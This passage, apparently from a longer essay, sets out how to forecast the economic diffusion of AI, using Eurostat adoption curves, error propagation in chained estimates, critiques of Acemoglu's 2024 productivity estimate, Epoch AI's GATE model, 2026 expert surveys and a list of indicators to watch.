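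Self-driving cars offer some early evidence that AI will spread slowly where errors are serious. Kapoor and colleagues say that people resist the cars even though they are safer than human drivers. Better performance may therefore not win quick acceptance, and a forecaster would need to track both accident rates and what regulators and insurers allow.

Tests of AI's ability to do research are harder to repeat, because a model may learn about a human discovery as soon as someone publishes it. To test successive models fairly, researchers would have to agree to keep a supply of discoveries secret until each new model had tried to match them. Even then, a model that could reinvent training methods might not be able to do other work, such as running a hospital.

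According to a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan also said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. Agents have improved a great deal since he said this, but people could still disagree about whether any of them meets that description. A clearer test would be to give the same assistant to a random sample of people, with no training or technical help, and measure how much of their routine work it still does after six months.

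## Building a forecast of AI diffusion

Companies and governments have to plan for AI before anyone knows which side of this dispute is right. The errors that forecasters made about 3D printing suggest a method with seven steps:

1. Name the outcome and the date. "AI will transform accounting" can never fail, whereas "in 2030, a quarter of small accountancy firms will file some tax returns that no person has checked" can. The forecast should also name the survey that will decide it, because surveys that count different things give very different adoption rates.
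2. Use the cost buyers face. For AI, this is the cost per accepted task, not the price of a token.
3. List the preconditions, with a likely date for each. The last to arrive sets the pace. Hearing-aid makers had scanners and design software several years before they had a good enough printer.
4. Allow for rivals to improve. A worker who competes with AI may use it too and charge less for the same task.
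5. Estimate the ceiling from evidence other than early growth.
6. Give a range, and say what would lead to each end of it.
7. Say in advance what would change the forecast.

A forecaster can easily combine the preconditions wrongly by ignoring what they have in common. If a product needs four things, and each has an 80% chance of being ready by 2030, the chance that all four are ready is only 41% (0.8⁴) if they are independent, but 80% if a single advance would deliver all four. An AI agent that could clean up a firm's records could probably also connect its software and write the tests, but it could not change the law on liability.

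An honest forecast range can still be too wide to be useful. In *Which Tasks Are Cost-Effective to Automate with Computer Vision?*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) complain that a McKinsey report put AI adoption among businesses anywhere from 4% to 55%, which left readers unsure what to conclude. A wide range is more useful if the forecaster ties each end to something people can observe, such as whether firms still check every result the AI produces.

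### Errors in chained estimates

Many forecasts multiply several estimates together, as McKinsey's did for 3D printing. Suppose a forecaster is estimating what share of office work AI will do in 2030 and, for simplicity, treats all firms as the same size. The middle column of the table gives the estimates, and the outer columns give the true values if every estimate is wrong by a factor of 1.5 in the same direction.

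| Factor | Truth if estimates are too high | Estimate | Truth if estimates are too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| Share of their work that suits AI | 27% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of that work they give to AI | 33% | 50% | 75% |
| Share of the results they accept | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| AI's share of all office work | 1.4% | 7.2% | 36% |

No single estimate looks foolish, but four errors of 1.5 multiply to an error of about five (1.5⁴ = 5.06).

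Some of the errors cancel if they are unrelated. If each of n factors is typically off by a factor of f, their product is typically off by about f^√n, compared with fⁿ when all the errors are in the same direction. For four factors and f = 1.5, that is a factor of 2.25 instead of 5.06, which gives a range of about 3% to 16%.

For AI, the wider range is safer because a better model raises all four factors. It suits more tasks, firms trust it with more of them, more of its work is acceptable, and more firms find it worth buying. Forecasters who assume AI won't improve will therefore tend to underestimate every factor. McKinsey made the opposite mistake with 3D printing by greatly overestimating how much people wanted to print.

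### The ceiling on firms' use of AI

Extending Eurostat's adoption rates for 2023–2025 to 2030 requires a guess about the ceiling K. On a logistic curve, the quantity

ln(A / (K − A))

rises by the same amount r each year, where A is the adoption rate. The 2023 and 2025 figures therefore fix r once we choose K. If K is 40%, r is 0.69 a year, and if K is 100%, r is 0.52.

| Year | Curve with a 40% ceiling | Curve with a 100% ceiling | Eurostat |
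|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 8.1% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| 2024 | 13.4% | 12.9% | 13.5% |
| 2025 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 2026 | 26.6% | 29.6% | – |
| 2030 | 39% | 77% | – |

The two forecasts for 2030 differ by a factor of two, but the curves are half a percentage point apart in 2024, the only year for which they can be tested so far. Eurostat's figure is slightly closer to the lower curve, but a small change in who answered the survey, or in how they understood the question, could have put it closer to the upper one.

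Neither curve fits the years before 2023. Extended backwards, they put adoption in 2021 at 2–3%, but The Sofia Globe reports that it was 7.7%. A curve fitted to the 2021 and 2023 figures would have predicted about 8.5% for 2025 whatever its ceiling, less than half the actual figure. Adoption sped up after chatbots made AI useful to firms that had never considered it, and the earlier data contained no sign of this.

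No EU-wide figure for 2026 was available in early December, but national results suggest a high ceiling. Adoption grew by 42–52% in Germany, Finland and Latvia, compared with 33% on the lower curve and 48% on the higher one. These three countries may not be typical, but 55% of Finnish firms already use AI, which is stronger evidence than the growth rates. EU adoption could still level off at 40%, but only if many other countries stopped far below Finland.

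Other business software gives a better idea of where AI adoption might stop. Statistics Finland reports that 85% of Finnish firms use cloud services, while 59% use software to manage customer relationships. In Latvia the figures are 50.1% and 20.0%, according to Centrālā statistikas pārvalde, and both are still rising. AI has more uses than customer-management software, so the figures for cloud services are probably the better guide. Among Finnish firms with at least 100 employees, 83% already use AI.

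Firms' own plans suggest a similar level. In the Eurobarometer survey of smaller companies, 42% already used AI or automated management systems, and The Brussels Times reports that another 21% planned to. Together that makes 63%, although some of these systems contain no AI and some firms will not carry out their plans.

A ceiling between 60% and 90% therefore seems more plausible than 40%. Curves with those ceilings reach 54% and 72% in 2030, which is a reasonable range for the adoption rate. An EU figure for 2026 well below 27% would be a reason to lower this range, and a figure well above 30% would be a reason to raise it. The EU's target for 2030 doesn't help narrow the range. It calls for at least 75% of firms to use AI, cloud services or big data, according to Teraz.sk's *Eurobarometer ukázal častejšie využívanie AI v podnikoch v EÚ* (2026), so a firm could count towards the target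 without using AI.

### Two estimates from 2024

The best-known low forecast of AI's economic effect is a chained estimate. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, over ten years. About 20% of the work in the American economy, measured by pay, was exposed to AI. He assumed that 23% of that work would be worth automating within the decade, that AI would cut its labour cost by 27%, and that labour made up a little over half of the total cost:

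0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.55 ≈ 0.007

The result is a gain of about 0.7% in ten years, or less than 0.1% a year.

The 23% comes from Svanberg, Li and colleagues' *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), a study of computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. It compared the cost of building and running a vision system with the wages the system would save. MIT CSAIL's *Rethinking AI's impact* describes the 23% as the share of wages for vision tasks that was "currently" worth automating. Acemoglu therefore used an estimate of what was worth automating at the time as a forecast for the following decade, and applied a result about computer vision to every kind of AI.

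Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, by some of the same researchers, predicted that automation would come in two phases. Firms would quickly automate the tasks that were already profitable to automate. Progress would then slow until costs fell sharply or new ways of selling AI emerged. For work with text and code, both changes came within about two years, as models became much cheaper and firms could rent one instead of paying for their own system.

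The group's later work shows why sharing a system matters so much. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) examined 420 vision tasks in 263 occupations and asked 3,778 people who knew the work how accurate a system would need to be. The cost of improving accuracy rises steeply as a system approaches perfection. Suppose halving a system's errors takes ten times the spending, and 90% accuracy costs $1,000 a year. Then 95% costs $10,000 and 97.5% costs $100,000. If each percentage point saves a firm $1,000 in labour, a firm on its own stops at 90%, because the next five points would cost another $9,000 and save only $5,000. A hundred firms sharing one system would pay for 97.5%, which would cost them $1,000 each.

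Li and colleagues found that when each firm pays for its own system, the work worth automating accounts for only about 11% of the pay for vision tasks, and most of the saving comes from automating part of a task. That percentage rises sharply if the whole economy shares the systems. Li and colleagues expect people and AI to keep dividing many tasks between them in the long run, because the last few points of accuracy cost more than the labour they save. But if each new general model is more accurate at no extra cost to its users, firms will move closer to full automation than the study implies.

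Acemoglu's other inputs are also out of date. The 27% saving is an average from two experiments with early AI assistants, one on writing and one on customer support. AI agents now complete whole tasks that those assistants could only help with. If 40% of work were exposed, half of it were worth automating and the saving were 40%, the same multiplication would give a gain of more than 4%, over six times his figure.

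Acemoglu also left out gains from better science because they might take more than ten years to arrive. The economist Tyler Cowen objected in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that a forecast would mislead if large gains came in years ten to fifteen. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, another critique, starts from the four ways in which Acemoglu said AI could raise productivity. His estimate covers automating tasks and helping people with them, but not improving work that machines already do or creating new kinds of work.

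His forecast may still turn out to be close. It runs to about 2034, and a gain of 0.07% a year is too small to detect in two years of data. AI has already become more capable and cheaper than he assumed, but the Danish chatbot study and the four-country survey of executives both found little effect so far, which is consistent with his expectation that the economy would gain little at first.

### GATE and the forecasts of 2026

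Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the world economy, starting from computing power instead of a fixed list of tasks. Investment in chips and research lets AI automate more tasks, which raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips. GATE produces scenarios based on its users' assumptions rather than a single forecast.

One of those assumptions, ρ, measures how easily tasks can replace one another. If AI multiplies the output of half of all tasks by x and leaves the other half unchanged, the standard formula for total output, relative to its starting level, is

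(½x^ρ + ½)^(1/ρ)

With x = 10, output rises 5.5-fold if ρ = 1, meaning that more of one task fully makes up for less of another. It rises about 3.2-fold as ρ approaches 0, and only 1.8-fold if ρ = −1, because the unchanged tasks then limit total output. GATE keeps ρ constant over time, although Epoch AI expects the true relationship between human and AI work to change.

GATE includes the cost of expanding factories and computing capacity quickly, but it has no separate stage in which firms test AI, rewrite procedures or wait for approval. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model leaves out shortages of training data and rules that could reserve some jobs for people. These omissions make its scenarios too fast. GATE also leaves out AI's contribution to research outside computing, which could make the scenarios too slow.

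Instead of modelling any of this, researchers can survey people for their overall judgement. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from March 2026, asked economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, people with a record of accurate forecasts and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but annual GDP growth of only 2.5%. Typical official and private forecasts are 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

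The respondents also considered a scenario of very rapid progress, with AI better than people at many mental and physical tasks by 2030. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes the results for 2050: growth of 3.5% a year and about 10 million fewer American jobs. An economy growing at that rate for 25 years would end up about 27% larger than one growing at 2.5%. That would be a major change, though a small one for a world with such capable machines.

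*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the gap between high and low forecasts largely to different assumptions about AI's ability. High forecasts assume that AI will match people at almost everything and then improve itself, while low ones assume small gains held back by slow adoption. The survey suggests that ability explains only part of the disagreement, because experts told to assume highly capable AI still predicted moderate growth. They evidently expect a long delay before the economy benefits from what AI can do.

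The economists surveyed may have put too little weight on rapid progress. *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (InvestmentNews, 2026) reports that the average economist gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress, but the survey closed in February 2026. Between March and October, OpenAI's estimate of its agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours doubled. Such news should raise the odds of the rapid scenario. It should change the forecast within that scenario only if it also shows that firms can put AI to use faster.

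| Forecast | Result | Assumption about ability | Assumption about adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | About 0.7% more productivity in ten years | Similar to early chatbots | Firms automate 23% of exposed work |
| GATE, 2025 | Varies with the user's settings | Grows with computing power | Limited by investment and by tasks AI can't do |
| Li and colleagues, 2026 | 11% of pay for vision tasks worth automating, far more if firms share systems | High accuracy is very expensive | Firms choose the cheapest mix of people and AI |
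| Executives in four countries, 2026 | 1.4% more productivity and 0.7% fewer jobs in three years | Each executive's own view | Each executive's plans for one firm |
| Survey of economists and others, 2026 | 2.5% annual growth, or 3.5% in 2050 after rapid progress | Substantial advances by 2030 | A long delay, implied by the answers |

The executives expect annual productivity growth nearly seven times as high as Acemoglu forecast. The true gap is somewhat smaller, because they were asked about output per worker, which, unlike Acemoglu's measure, also rises when firms buy more equipment.

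### Indicators to watch

The adoption rate will soon be a poor guide to how fast AI is changing work, because most firms will use AI for something. Four other measures track this better.

| Indicator | Reading that favours slow diffusion | Reading that favours fast diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per accepted task | Model prices fall, but checking and failures keep the total almost level | The total falls by a fifth or more with each new generation of models |
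| Depth of use | Adopters still use AI for a few functions and a few hours a week | AI does a growing share of the work in ordinary industries, not only in software |
| Time from pilot to routine use | It stays at a year or more, and firms abandon many pilots | It shortens from one year's pilots to the next |
| Spending on reorganisation | It stays low, and so does depth of use | It rises and depth follows, or it falls while depth keeps rising |

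The thresholds are judgement calls, but choosing them now prevents a forecaster from explaining away an awkward result later. In the $200 example, the cost per accepted task fell by 23% when Claude Fable 5.2 replaced its predecessor, so a fall of a fifth per generation is possible on some work. To measure the cost per accepted task, a firm would have to record how long people spend checking and repairing AI's work, which few bills or surveys show.

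Companies' use of AI is still shallow. The Brussels Times reports that only 2% of the companies in the Eurobarometer survey fully automate decisions. According to Euronews' *IA générative* (2026), only 21% of EU firms that use generative AI already see benefits. If that share stayed near a fifth as more firms adopted generative AI, it would suggest that new users were repeating the early users' shallow experiments.

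Researchers need to count failed pilots as well as successful ones. If three pilots out of ten reach routine use in six months and firms drop the other seven, an average based only on the successful pilots is six months, which makes adoption look fast. Researchers could get a fair measure by following every pilot that began in a given year and counting how many were in routine use one and two years later.

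Spending on reorganisation, which includes training, cleaning up data and redesigning jobs, is hard to interpret by itself, and firms rarely record these costs separately. A low figure could mean that firms are keeping their old procedures, as factories did when they replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor, or that AI agents now do the preparation cheaply. Forecasters can distinguish the two by measuring depth of use, which would rise only in the second case.

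A forecaster can decide beforehand how much each reading should change the forecast. Suppose she gives fast and slow diffusion equal chances, and thinks pilot times have a 60% chance of halving within two years if diffusion is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow. If they do halve, the odds of fast diffusion rise to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. A second reading of the same strength would raise the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%, but only if it were independent of the first. If shorter pilots and deeper use were both reported by the same few software companies, the second reading would add very little.
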